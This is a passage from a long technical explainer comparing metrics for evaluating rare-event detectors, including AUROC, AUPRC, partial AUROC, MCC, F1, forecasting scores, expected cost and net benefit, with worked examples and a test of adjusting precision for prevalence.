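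The third theorem considers two groups of people, A and B, where positives are much rarer in A and the detector's scores are accurate probabilities for A. As prevalence in A approaches zero, the mistake whose correction would raise AUPRC most is almost certainly in B. Choosing models by AUPRC would therefore favour improvements for B, the group where positives are more common.

McDermott and colleagues tested whether AUPRC favours groups with more positives, using simulated groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive. Repeatedly choosing the change that most raised AUPRC improved the ranking in the 5% group far more than in the 1% group, and in one version it lowered the 1% group's AUROC. Choosing by AUROC improved both. The simulated groups had only 100 or 200 members each, so the 1% group had one or two positives, which is very few for measuring AUROC. On four real data sets covering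 income, reoffending, law school and hospital patients, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. The bias towards the group with more positives grew with the difference in prevalence (rank correlation 0.905), but it was mild.

They also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC when classes are imbalanced, and found it in 424. Of these, 167 gave no source, and 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The paper usually cited was Davis and Goadrich, which argued that the precision-recall curve is more informative but did not say that its area is the better way to choose between models.

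### Which thresholds matter?

The two sides mostly answer different questions, and neither has made a mathematical error that would settle the dispute. McDermott and colleagues explicitly recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody knows how the models will be used, because without known costs or a threshold they see no reason to prefer fixing one mistake over another. Saito and Rehmsmeier want to know what fraction of alerts will be correct at a particular prevalence, which AUROC doesn't measure. For example, the detector of hijacked AI agents described above had an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of 0.076 at a 2% attack rate.

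A tester who knows an event is rare already knows something about which thresholds are useful, but AUROC does not use this information. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 0.90, half of the alerts can be correct only if the false-positive rate f is below 0.09%. The strip of the ROC plot to the left of that value is 0.0009 wide, so it can contribute at most 0.0009 to the AUROC. The other 99.9% of the plot's width covers operating points that nobody would choose. Treating all mistakes equally is neutral if the threshold could be anywhere, but for a rare-event detector it makes the comparison depend almost entirely on thresholds that are out of the question.

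McDermott and colleagues do recommend AUPRC in one situation, where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups isn't a concern, such as choosing which molecules to test in a laboratory. That description fits many rare-event detectors. They prefer AUROC for early cancer screening, because the most harmful mistakes there are cancers that get low scores. They are right to give those cancers more weight, but even breast-screening clinics recall only about 12% of patients, so most of the ROC plot is irrelevant to them as well.

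AUPRC emphasizes the highest-scored cases, which matter most for rare events, but how strongly depends on the prevalence in the test set. If the detector will be used at a different prevalence, AUPRC's weights are wrong too. On a balanced test set, detectors A and B have AUPRCs of 0.84 and 0.74, a gap that badly understates how much better A is for rare events.

### Partial AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

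A *partial AUROC* is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-positive rate, usually rescaled so that guessing still scores 0.5. Like the full AUROC, it doesn't depend on prevalence, but it leaves out thresholds with higher false-positive rates than the test allows. Up to f = 10%, detector A scores 0.71 and detector B 0.57. Richardson and colleagues used the same limit on their antibody data, where the classifier Paragraph beat a simple baseline by 0.07 in partial AUROC, compared with 0.02 in full AUROC (0.89 against 0.87) and 0.09 in AUPRC.

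In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, Baker, Bosch and colleagues defend AUROC in a dispute about predicting outcomes such as school dropout. They also recommend partial AUROC when only some thresholds are of interest. They think it is useful even when a single threshold matters, because data shift over time, and a model that also does well at nearby thresholds is a safer choice than one known to do well only at that threshold.

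A partial AUROC depends on the chosen limit on the false-positive rate, f, and 10% is far too high for most rare events. Richardson and colleagues suggest a limit of 10% for a researcher who can afford to test 100 antibodies out of 100,000, and advise changing the limit only in powers of ten so that results from different studies stay comparable. At 10%, the researcher would have nearly 10,000 false positives. A limit of 0.1% would allow about 100, which matches the testing budget.

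A simpler option is to report *recall at a fixed false-positive rate*, which is the height of the ROC curve at one chosen value of f. The tester raises the threshold until the detector flags, say, 0.1% of negatives, then measures the share of positives it still catches. This gives 0.18 for detector A and 0.004 for detector B, a far more useful comparison than their AUROCs, which are both 0.8. The tester can choose f from the required precision, using the limits worked out earlier, or from the number of false alerts a team can handle. A team that sees 100,000 harmless cases a day and can investigate 50 false alerts needs f = 0.05%.

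Recall at a fixed false-positive rate f doesn't depend on the prevalence of the test set, and it is easy to explain to the people who will handle the alerts. A reader can also convert it to precision at any number k of negatives per positive with R/(R + k·f), where R is the recall. Like every metric based on f, it depends on the mix of negatives. It also requires many negatives, since a set with 1,000 of them can only measure f in steps of 0.1%. Because it describes only one point on the curve, two detectors whose curves cross nearby may rank in the opposite order at a slightly different f. Reporting recall at false-positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% mostly solves this last problem.

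Other proposals modify the ROC plot. The concentrated ROC curve, which Saito and Rehmsmeier included in their comparison, stretches the left edge of the plot. With their setting, a false-positive rate of 0.16 appears at 0.67. It isn't obvious how to choose the amount of stretching. *The VOROS* turns the curve into a surface and measures the volume over it, so a tester can specify a range of error costs instead of an exact figure.

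### Average precision at a chosen prevalence

Testers who prefer precision can correct it for the test set's ratio of negatives to positives. Siblini et al. fix a reference prevalence π₀, with k₀ negatives per positive, and multiply the count of false positives by k₀/k, so precision at each threshold becomes R/(R + k₀·f). Averaging this over the positives gives the average precision the detector would have at π₀, provided the mix of negatives stays the same. On a card-fraud data set with 0.17% positives, the formula agreed closely with a slower method, which discards negatives at random until k₀ remain per positive and averages the results of 1,000 such attempts. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on interpreting language models, applies the same correction to F1.

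The choice of π₀ can change which model ranks best. Siblini et al. compared how different metrics ranked 30 models on each of 614 classification problems. On problems with roughly balanced classes, the metrics mostly agreed, and the lowest average rank correlation between any two was 0.81. On the four problems with less than 1% positives, they often disagreed about the best model. On those four, AUPRC recalculated for a balanced set (π₀ = 50%) ranked models more like AUROC than like ordinary AUPRC. Much of the disagreement between AUROC and AUPRC therefore comes from how heavily each one counts a false positive. Setting π₀ to 50% removes the reason for using precision, so the sensible choice is the prevalence the detector will meet in use, or several values if nobody knows it.

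Simple corrections don't remove the effect of prevalence on AUPRC. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the guesser's score from AUPRC, dividing by it, and rescaling the range between it and 1, but the results still changed with the class ratio. No single adjustment can suit both detectors A and B, because when k goes from 1 to 10, AUPRC minus π rises from 0.34 to 0.42 for A but falls from 0.24 to 0.14 for B.

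### Flaws in the precision-recall plot

Part of the precision-recall plot is out of reach for any detector, however bad. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, give an example with 100 positives and 200 negatives. A recall of 0.6 with a precision of 0.2 would need 60 true positives and 240 false positives, and there are only 200 negatives to flag. In general precision can't be lower than R/(R + k), its value when the detector flags every negative. The area under that lower limit is

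smallest possible AUPRC = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π)/π

which is 0.31 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.05 at 10% and 0.005 at 1%. If a tester discards negatives to turn a 1% set into a balanced one, even the worst possible ranking gains 0.3.

Boyd and colleagues propose subtracting this minimum and rescaling so that scores run from 0 to 1. The correction hardly matters within a single rare-event data set, where the minimum is about π/2. It helps more when someone averages scores over data sets with different class ratios, but Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't make those scores comparable. A guesser still gets a rescaled score of 0.28 on a balanced data set and 0.005 when 1% of cases are positive.

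Davis and Goadrich showed that a straight line between two points on a precision-recall plot overstates performance, because precision doesn't change linearly with recall. Their extreme case has 433 positives, 56,164 negatives and a single measured point, with a precision of 1 at a recall of 0.02. A straight line from that point to the end of the curve gives an AUPRC of 0.50, but the correct figure is 0.031. Average precision avoids this problem because it uses only the measured points.

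Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, object to the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) because it takes an ordinary average of precisions, whereas F1 combines precision and recall with a harmonic mean. They consider the mixture meaningless. They rescale both axes, replacing precision with precision gain, 1 − f/R, and recall with recall gain, 1 − (1 − R)/(k·R). On the new plot, straight lines between points are correct, a detector that flags everything is always in the bottom right corner, and the area is directly related to the average of a similarly rescaled F1. Across 886 classification tasks with 30 models each, the new area and AUPRC picked different best models in 24% of tasks, while AUPRC and AUROC picked different ones in 29%.

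The precision-recall-gain plot works worst for rare events. Siblini et al. found it hardly usable under extreme imbalance because nearly all the values are close to 1. At 1,000 negatives per positive, a detector with a recall of 0.5 has a recall gain of 0.999. Precision gain can also be close to 1 even when nearly all alerts are false.

Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, reported the further problem that the area is sometimes undefined. The calculation starts at a recall gain of 0, where recall equals the prevalence, but precision has no value until the detector flags something. If the highest score belongs to a positive, the first point on the curve has a recall of at least 1 divided by the number of positives, which is often already higher than the prevalence in small or very imbalanced sets. If only one positive has the highest score, recall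 at the first point exceeds the prevalence whenever the total number of cases is larger than the square of the number of positives, so 100 positives are too few for a test set of more than 10,000 cases. The problem does not arise when the highest score belongs to a negative.

Sutariya and Petersen offer a partial area under the curve that starts at a higher recall gain. On a test set like Altman's, with 14 positives among 6,713 recordings, if the highest-scored recording is a positive, the curve would start at a recall gain of 0.973, so the area would cover less than 3% of the axis.

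## Which single score suits a rare event?

A single score summarizes a detector's recall and false-positive rate at a fixed threshold and the prevalence of the event, but popular scores treat these three numbers very differently. Besides F1, the usual candidates are *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and specificity; the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), the correlation between true classes and alerts when both are coded as 0 or 1; and *expected cost*, the sum of the errors, with each kind weighted by the harm it does.

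In terms of counts,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

It runs from −1, when every case is wrong, through 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect detector. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

MCC = (R − f) × √(π(1 − π)/(q(1 − q)))

where q is the share of all cases that the detector flags. R − f depends only on the detector, while the square root also depends on the prevalence.

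The next table shows all four scores for the detector with R = 0.90 and f = 0.01. Expected cost counts a missed positive as 50 times as harmful as a false alert, and is given as a multiple of the cost of never raising an alert. A lower expected cost is better, and a value above 1 means that the detector does more harm than good.

| k | Balanced accuracy | MCC | F1 | Relative expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
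| 1 | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.942 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.945 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.945 | 0.649 | 0.621 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.945 | 0.271 | 0.151 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.945 | 0.089 | 0.018 | 2.10 |

Balanced accuracy stays the same as negatives grow, because it uses only R and f. It carries the same information as R − f, also called *informedness* or Youden's index. Chicco and colleagues explain informedness with students who sit a yes/no exam unprepared, look up some of the answers and guess the rest. A student who looks up a quarter of the answers has an informedness of 0.25 on average, however many of the correct answers are "yes". Informedness therefore measures how far a detector is from guessing. It doesn't measure whether the alerts are worth reading, since 99% of them are false in the last row.

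### F1 can reverse the order of two detectors

Brabec and colleagues found that F1 rankings can flip as prevalence changes, as in the earlier examples. This can happen without extreme imbalance, for example between a lenient detector with R = 0.95 and f = 0.05 and a strict one with R = 0.70 and f = 0.005.

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at k = 1 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| F1 at k = 100 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
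| MCC at k = 1 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| MCC at k = 100 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Balanced accuracy at any k | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Precision at k = 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Precision at k = 100 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

The F1 scores cross at k ≈ 8, a prevalence of about 11%, and the MCCs cross at almost the same point. In the ROC plot, operating points with equal MCC lie on ellipses. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* shows that the shape of these ellipses depends on prevalence, so a change in prevalence can change which detector has the higher MCC.

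As with the earlier pair of detectors, adding negatives at fixed thresholds never changes which detector has the higher precision, because the order depends only on R/f, which is 140 for the strict detector and 19 for the lenient one. But precision can't serve as the single score, because a detector that flags only one obvious positive and misses the other 99 has a precision of 1.

### The case for MCC

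*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) argues for MCC because it is high only if recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value are all high, while a high F1 guarantees only high recall and precision. In one of the paper's six invented examples, a classifier flags 90 of 91 sick patients and all 9 healthy ones, which gives an F1 of 0.95 but an MCC of −0.03.

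That is a good reason to distrust F1 when positives are the majority, but in rare-event detection they are the minority. In the two examples where only 10 or 11 patients in 100 are sick, F1 is 0.17 and 0.29, and MCC is −0.19 and 0.31. Chicco and Jurman consider both scores a fair warning of poor performance in these examples.

F1 and MCC agree because specificity and negative predictive value are close to 1 for any usable detector of a rare event, so requiring them to be high, as MCC does, adds almost nothing. Chicco and Jurman state that if true negatives grow while the other three counts stay fixed, MCC approaches TP/√((TP + FN)(TP + FP)). That equals √(R × precision), the geometric mean of recall and precision. F1 is their harmonic mean, so for rare events, choosing between F1 and MCC amounts to choosing how to average recall and precision. For the detector in the first table, the limit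 gives 0.653 at k = 100, and the exact MCC is 0.649.

MCC and F1 sometimes rank detectors differently. A detector with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.10 has an MCC of about 0.30 and an F1 of 0.18. One with a recall of 0.20 and a precision of 0.40 has an MCC of about 0.28 and an F1 of 0.27. The first detector is slightly better by MCC, but the second is much better by F1, because F1 is a harmonic mean and drops more than MCC when precision and recall are far apart.

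In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, Chicco and Jurman (2023) describe a classifier tested on hospital records of hepatitis C patients. Its AUROC was 0.781, but its precision was almost zero and its MCC was 0.135. They see this as proof that AUROC makes a poor classifier look good. It does show that AUROC leaves out precision, but reporting precision would have shown this more directly. The comparison is also uneven, because AUROC covers every threshold, while they calculated MCC only at the conventional 0.5, which may be a bad threshold for imbalanced data.

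Most recently, Chicco and Jurman (2025), in *Comment on “Using genomic data and machine learning to predict antibiotic resistance”*, object to a tutorial that had recommended accuracy and F1. They suggest using MCC together with the four basic rates. Positives are the majority in every worked example, including one with 90 true positives, 5 false positives, 1 true negative and 4 false negatives, where F1 is 0.95 and MCC is 0.135. They also concede that MCC is no "silver bullet" because it can be undefined, for instance when a detector never raises an alert, though in 2020 they had proposed scoring such cases as 0.

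None of this tests MCC on rare events. The 2023 paper's 70,000 simulated tasks had between 5% and 50% positives. The real data set in the 2020 and 2021 papers has 62 people, 40 of whom have colon cancer. Each test set was a fifth of the data, about 12 people.

### Objections to MCC

*On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (Zhu, 2020) argues that MCC doesn't suit imbalanced data because it "deteriorates seriously" there. MCC does deteriorate. For any recall and specificity, it tends to 0 as prevalence tends to 0 (Chicco and Jurman, 2023).

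MCC's dependence on prevalence is useful if the test set has the prevalence that the detector will meet. In that case, the fall in MCC from 0.649 at k = 100 to 0.089 at k = 10,000 reflects a real and large increase in false alerts, which a constant score would not show. If the prevalence is an arbitrary result of how somebody collected the data, MCC partly measures that arbitrary choice. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) lists this dependence as an obstacle to comparing results from different data sets.

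Chicco and colleagues accept the point and illustrate it with two publications. Classifier A has a recall and specificity of 0.7 on balanced data, which gives an MCC of 0.4. Classifier B has 0.8 for both on data with 5% positives, which gives an MCC of 0.3. B is better on either data set, but a reader comparing the published MCCs would choose A. Although their paper argues for MCC over informedness, they correctly advise comparing informedness when results come from different sources.

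A low MCC does not necessarily mean that a classifier is guessing. With a recall of 0.99, a specificity of 0.95 and one positive in 1,000 cases, MCC is about 0.14 and precision is 0.019. A flagged case is therefore about 19 times as likely to be positive as a case picked at random.

For a two-class detector, an extra error can't raise an MCC that is zero or more, because it enlarges the denominator and either lowers the numerator or leaves it unchanged. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that adding errors can raise MCC, in one example from 0.00 to 0.07, but that example must involve at least three classes.

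### A 2026 comparison for anomaly detection

Hermary and colleagues compared AUROC, AUPRC, F1 and MCC by calculating each score for every combination of recall and specificity, at the prevalence of each benchmark in their list above. They rescaled MCC to run from 0 to 1, so random guessing scores 0.5.

Their simulations of random guessing support using scores that depend on a threshold. Over 100 runs at each class ratio, F1 and MCC were rarely more than 0.05 from their averages, but AUROC could reach about 0.75 by chance.

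The rescaled MCC is hard to read when anomalies are very rare, because nearly all its values cluster near 0.5. On the benchmark with 0.19% anomalies, a detector that misses every anomaly and flags 90% of the normal cases scores above 0.4. The detector with R = 0.90 and f = 0.01 would score 0.68 there. That is a small gap between a useless detector and a decent one.

Among the benchmarks with few anomalies, AUROC and MCC agreed most closely and AUROC and F1 least. That comparison gives equal weight to every combination of recall and specificity, including the many where a detector flags half of all normal cases. Only a small part of that range is usable for a rare event, and MCC and F1 are nearly the same measure there. Hermary and colleagues don't recommend a single best score, but they report that anomaly-detection researchers generally avoid balanced scores because those scores don't reflect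 the class mix in operation.

### How many false alerts is one miss worth?

Any single score implies an exchange rate between missed positives and false alerts, even if nobody chose it. The rate is the number of extra false alerts that would cancel the gain from catching one more positive. For accuracy, the rate is always 1. For balanced accuracy, it is k, because each negative counts for 1/k as much as each positive. For F1, it is 2/F1 − 1. For MCC, the rate has no simple formula, but it is close to 2/precision − 1 when positives are rare.

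For the detector with R = 0.90 and f = 0.01, the exchange rates are:

| k | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 12 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 112 | 223 |

Ranking detectors by balanced accuracy at k = 10,000 means accepting up to 10,000 extra false alerts for each additional positive detected. That might be right when screening for a pandemic virus, but it is absurd for filtering spam.

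With F1 and MCC, the rate also depends on the detector. At k = 100, F1 implies 6.3 false alerts per miss for the lenient detector and 2.1 for the strict one. The lower a detector's F1, the less the score penalizes its next false alert relative to a miss, which seems backwards. The theorem by Lipton and colleagues that the best threshold for F1 is half the best F1 is equivalent, because a case with probability F1/2 has odds of 2/F1 − 1 to 1 against being positive, and 2/F1 − 1 is also the number of false alerts per miss.

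### Scores from weather forecasting

Forecasters have dealt with rare events for longer than machine-learning researchers have, and one of their standard scores is F1 in disguise. The *critical success index* (CSI), or threat score, is TP/(TP + FP + FN), the share of correct alerts among all cases where there was an alert or an event. G. K. Gilbert proposed it in 1884 in response to Finley's forecasts. It equals R/(1 + k·f), and

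F1 = 2·CSI/(1 + CSI),

so the two always rank detectors in the same order. CSI is lower unless both are 0 or 1. At k = 100 it is 0.45 for the detector in the first table, whose F1 is 0.62.

CSI, MCC and informedness are harder to interpret for forecasts of increasingly rare events than for a fixed detector. A weather service might check its forecasts of more than 10 mm of rain in a day, then 50 mm, then 100 mm. As the events get rarer, a sensible forecaster issues fewer warnings, so recall and the false-positive rate both drop. All three scores then shrink towards zero, and it is hard to tell whether the forecasts got worse or the scores fell only because the events were rarer.

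One of Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulated detectors has a false-positive rate of f = R⁴, where R is recall. If its threshold is always set so that it raises as many alerts as there are positives, precision equals recall and MCC equals R − f.

| k | Recall and precision | f | R − f (and MCC) | CSI | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.478 | 0.052 | 0.426 | 0.314 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.170 | 0.00083 | 0.169 | 0.093 | 0.60 |
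| 100,000 | 0.055 | 0.0000094 | 0.055 | 0.029 | 0.60 |

The last column is the *extremal dependence index*:

EDI = (ln f − ln R)/(ln f + ln R).

It is 0 for guessing, and it stays constant whenever recall is a fixed power of the false-positive rate, as it is here.

Stephenson and colleagues proposed EDI's predecessor, the *extreme dependency score*, in 2008 as a measure that would not go to zero for rare events. But it does not penalize false alerts, so a forecaster who warns of a storm every day gets the maximum score of 1. Ferro and Stephenson introduced EDI in 2011, along with a symmetric version that also uses ln(1 − R) and ln(1 − f). Both indices depend only on recall and the false-positive rate, and both are harder to game than the earlier score.

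EDI helps forecasters judge whether skill holds up as events become more extreme, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone should act on the alerts. The detector in the first table has an EDI of 0.955 at every k, and the lenient detector scores higher than the strict one (0.966 versus 0.874) however rare the positives are. Any detector that catches every positive gets an EDI of 1, even if it also flags half of the negatives.

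### Expected cost

A tester can avoid hidden exchange rates by stating one. If a miss costs C_miss and a false alert costs C_fa, the expected cost per case is

π(1 − R)·C_miss + (1 − π)·f·C_fa.

Dividing by π·C_miss, the cost of never raising an alert, gives

relative cost = (1 − R) + β·f, where β = k × C_fa/C_miss.

Prevalence and the harm from each type of error affect the ranking only through β. Making positives ten times rarer has the same effect as making misses ten times less harmful. Balanced accuracy is the special case β = 1.

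With 100 positives and 10,000 negatives, and a miss again counting as much as 50 false alerts, the first table's detector misses 10 positives and raises 100 false alerts, so its weighted error total is 10 × 50 + 100 = 600. The lenient detector's total is 5 × 50 + 500 = 750, and the strict one's is 30 × 50 + 50 = 1,550. Never raising an alert gives 5,000, and flagging everything gives 10,000. At k = 100, the lenient detector is therefore better than the strict one, with about half the total, even though its F1 is less than half as high.

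| k | Lenient | Strict | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 10.05 | 1.30 | 200 |

The order still reverses, but at k ≈ 280 rather than 8, and for a reason the tester can defend. The table also shows that at k = 10, flagging every case would cost less than using the strict detector, and that at k = 10,000, a team would do better to switch both detectors off or raise their thresholds.

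*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) argues that expected cost is a better measure than MCC, and notes that an influential comparison that ranked MCC first did not consider expected cost. It also shows that when two detectors have the same R − f, MCC favours the one whose decisions are split less evenly between positive and negative. For example, a detector with R = 0.99 and f = 0.10 has the same R − f as one with R = 0.90 and f = 0.01, but at k = 100 their MCCs are 0.28 and 0.65. Expected cost also favours the second detector if a miss counts for less than 100 false alerts, but favours the first if it counts for more.

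### The detection cost function in speaker recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used such a score since the 1990s to evaluate software that recognizes people by voice. Each trial asks whether a recording contains a given speaker, the *target*. NIST's *detection cost function* is the expected cost formula above, with the costs and the prior probability of a target fixed in advance, regardless of the share of targets in the test data.

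For years, through the 2008 evaluation, NIST set the cost of a miss at 10, the cost of a false alarm at 1 and the target prior at 1%, which gave a relative cost of (1 − R) + 9.9f. In the main 2010 test, it set both costs to 1 and lowered the prior to 0.1%, so the relative cost became (1 − R) + 999f. The detector with R = 0.90 and f = 0.01 would have scored 0.199 under the old rule and 10.09 under the new one, about ten times the score for rejecting every trial. Developers who had tuned their systems for the old rule had to care about false-positive rates well below 0.1%.

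NIST also uses two costs to separate poor ranking from a badly set threshold. The *actual* cost uses the threshold that the developers chose before seeing the answers, and the *minimum* cost uses the best threshold in hindsight. A large gap between them means that the system ranks trials well but its developers set the threshold badly.

### Net benefit

Doctors seldom put a price on a missed cancer, but they can often say how likely it would have to be before they ordered a biopsy. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, built a score on that answer, the *threshold probability* p_t:

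net benefit = πR − (1 − π)·f × p_t/(1 − p_t).

The last factor in net benefit is the weight of a false alert relative to a true positive. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 2% risk, but not below it, accepts 49 needless biopsies for each cancer found, so each false alert subtracts 1/49 as much as a true positive adds. A classifier that never raises an alert has a net benefit of 0.

At the rate of 50 to 1 used above, which corresponds to a p_t of about 1.96%, the first table's detector finds 90 positives at k = 100 and raises 100 false alerts, which count as much as 2 positives. Its net benefit is therefore 88 positives per 10,100 cases, compared with 85 for the lenient detector and 69 for the strict one. Net benefit always ranks detectors in the same order as expected cost, because it equals π minus the expected cost in units of one miss. It is positive exactly when precision exceeds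 p_t, so p_t is the minimum acceptable precision. Unlike a general rule that half of all alerts should be right, this minimum is based on the harm of each error.

People disagree about the threshold probability p_t, so Vickers and Elkin plot net benefit over the range of values that reasonable people might hold. If one detector has the highest net benefit across that range, people can choose it without agreeing on p_t. The tester also has to calculate net benefit using the event's prevalence where the detector will be used.

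The costs are guesses, which is the usual complaint about them, but F1 and MCC also build in guesses, and theirs change with the detector. A more serious limitation is that these formulas assign the same cost to every false alert. If a team can check only 50 alerts a day, the fifty-first takes up no time because nobody looks at it, but it may be a real positive. When review capacity is limited, recall at a fixed number of false alerts per day describes the situation better than any cost per false alert.

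## Can results from a balanced test set predict precision in deployment?

Precision, net benefit and expected cost all depend on the prevalence of positives, which is 50% in a balanced test set. Precision measured on such a set therefore does not predict precision at a prevalence of 0.1%. Recall and the false-positive rate from the same set are enough to calculate precision at 0.1%, provided that the positives and negatives in deployment resemble those in the test set.

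Suppose a detector flags 9,000 of 10,000 positives and 100 of 10,000 negatives, so its precision on the test set is 0.989. Predicting its precision in use takes three steps:

1. Measure R and f at the threshold that people will use. Here they are 0.90 and 0.01.
2. Estimate the prevalence in use and convert it to k. At a prevalence of 0.2%, k = 0.998/0.002 = 499.
3. Calculate R/(R + k·f) = 0.90/(0.90 + 4.99) = 0.15.

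Published evaluations often report recall and precision but not the false-positive rate, f. A reader can calculate it as f = R(1 − p)/(k·p), where R is recall, p is the reported precision and k is the test set's ratio of negatives to positives. On a balanced set, though, rounding can make this estimate very imprecise. A precision reported as 0.99 could be between 0.985 and 0.995, which at a recall of 0.90 means a false-positive rate between 0.45% and 1.4%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same detector would then have a precision between 6% and 17%.

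The calculation assumes that the positives and negatives in the test set each resemble those in deployment, and that only their proportions differ. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) states this as a rule for collecting data, that cases should be chosen by class alone and not by any of their features. Collecting whichever negatives are convenient breaks this rule and can distort the false-positive rate f, which depends on the mix of negatives.

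Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, add the condition that the class must cause the features. A tumour changes an X-ray, so healthy lungs should look much the same wherever tumours are rare or common. The condition fails for a detector that uses smoking history, because smoking causes cancer. If one region has more lung cancer because more people smoke there, more of its healthy people smoke too, so the false-positive rate f rises along with prevalence.

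### Cutting the test set down to the real ratio

Some testers distrust the formula and instead discard cases until the test set has the ratio they expect in use, as a 2019 paper on malware detection did. Brabec and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary and can add large errors. They treated an image classifier as a detector of one kind of lizard, which made up 0.1% of 50,000 test images. To get precision-recall curves for a prevalence of 1%, they applied the formula to all the images and, separately, discarded about 90% of the negatives at random, 30 times. The 30 curves varied considerably. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the full set contains about 50 false positives and a reduced set only about 5, so chance alone moves the measured rate by around 14% in the full set and 45% in a reduced set.

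Changing a balanced test set to a rare-event ratio usually means discarding positives, which makes the estimate of recall less reliable. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 contest in which 11 teams built programs to detect early cancer in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. The test set had 3,232 positive and 23,176 negative images, about 7 negatives per positive. The organizers expected about 100 negatives per positive in practice, so they drew 1,000 random samples of roughly 232 positives each and scored every sample against all the negatives.

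At 90% recall, the winning program had a precision of 0.320 on the full set and a median of 0.035 in the samples. Using the formula to convert 0.320 from the full set's ratio to 100 negatives per positive gives 0.033, which is nearly the same, without discarding any positives. At a fixed threshold, a recall of 0.90 is accurate to within about 1 percentage point when measured on 3,232 positives, but only to within about 4 on 232. The contest's main score was even more sensitive to the number of positives, because the threshold for 90% recall depends on the lowest-scoring tenth of them, 323 images in the full set and 23 in a sample. The winner came first in only 60% of the samples. Since every sample used the same negatives, the published intervals leave out the uncertainty in f.

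Brabec and colleagues showed that two example classifiers switched order by AUPRC when prevalence fell from 10% to 0.1%, and the contest also produced a real case of this reversal. The winner had the highest AUPRC on the full set, 0.822, but at 100 negatives per positive it was hardly ever first, and the runner-up had the highest median AUPRC, 0.532. The change was too consistent to be due to chance. A researcher who is free to pick the class ratio can therefore sometimes pick the winner, as Brabec and colleagues warn. They recommend plotting F1 and AUPRC against prevalence instead of reporting one value of each.

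They also prove a bound on how far errors in R and f can throw off the calculated precision. At any prevalence, the range of possible precisions is no wider than the larger of the two relative errors. If R is 0.60 ± 0.06 and f is 0.0010 ± 0.0001, both relative errors are 10%, so the range is at most 0.10 wide. If f is instead 0.0010 ± 0.0005, an error of only 0.05 percentage points, the bound rises to 0.50. The actual range is widest at a prevalence of about 0.15%, where precision could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.66.

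### A test of the formula on real data

The study of stock-index futures by Huang and colleagues offers a rare chance to compare the formula with simply assuming that precision stays the same. It examines data sets built by a detector, such as a list of "events" found by scanning prices. Users of such a list can't tell how many entries are false, because the false ones are those that fooled the detector. Huang and colleagues could count the false entries because US agencies and the Federal Reserve publish the dates of their announcements.

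Their detector scanned prices from 2010 to 2026 and accepted a date if the price moved far enough within two minutes. It ran on three lists of candidates:

| Candidates | Number | Real announcements | Accepted | False | Recall | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 140 | 126 | 0 | 0.90 | no negatives |
| First Fridays (jobs figures) | 200 | 164 | 122 | 11 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
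| Mid-month working days (consumer prices) | 1,569 | 165 | 596 | 487 | 0.66 | 0.35 |

The average precision on the first two lists was 0.955, which is 422% higher than the 0.183 measured on the third. The Bayes formula's estimate for the third list was only 3.3% too low.

That calculation used the third list's own recall and a theoretical f of 0.361, so it wasn't a forecast like the 0.955. For a fairer comparison, R and f can both be taken from the published counts for the list of Fridays. The formula then predicts a precision of 0.21 on the third list, about 13% too high. This is still far better than 0.955, but f was estimated from only 36 negatives, and its uncertainty alone would allow a precision anywhere from 0.14 to 0.31. The list of Federal Reserve meetings could not have helped because it has no negatives and so measures only recall.

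The formula is arithmetic, so its result is correct whenever recall (R) and the false-positive rate (f) are. The study tests whether R and f stay the same from one list to another. The false-positive rate stayed roughly the same, but recall was 0.90 for one list and about 0.67 for the others. The study also covers only one price series and one detector, at a prevalence of 10.5%, which is not very rare. The false-positive rate was so high because of a programming mistake. The code compared two-minute price moves with the typical one-second move, although two-minute moves are naturally about 11 times larger, so it flagged more than a third of ordinary periods.

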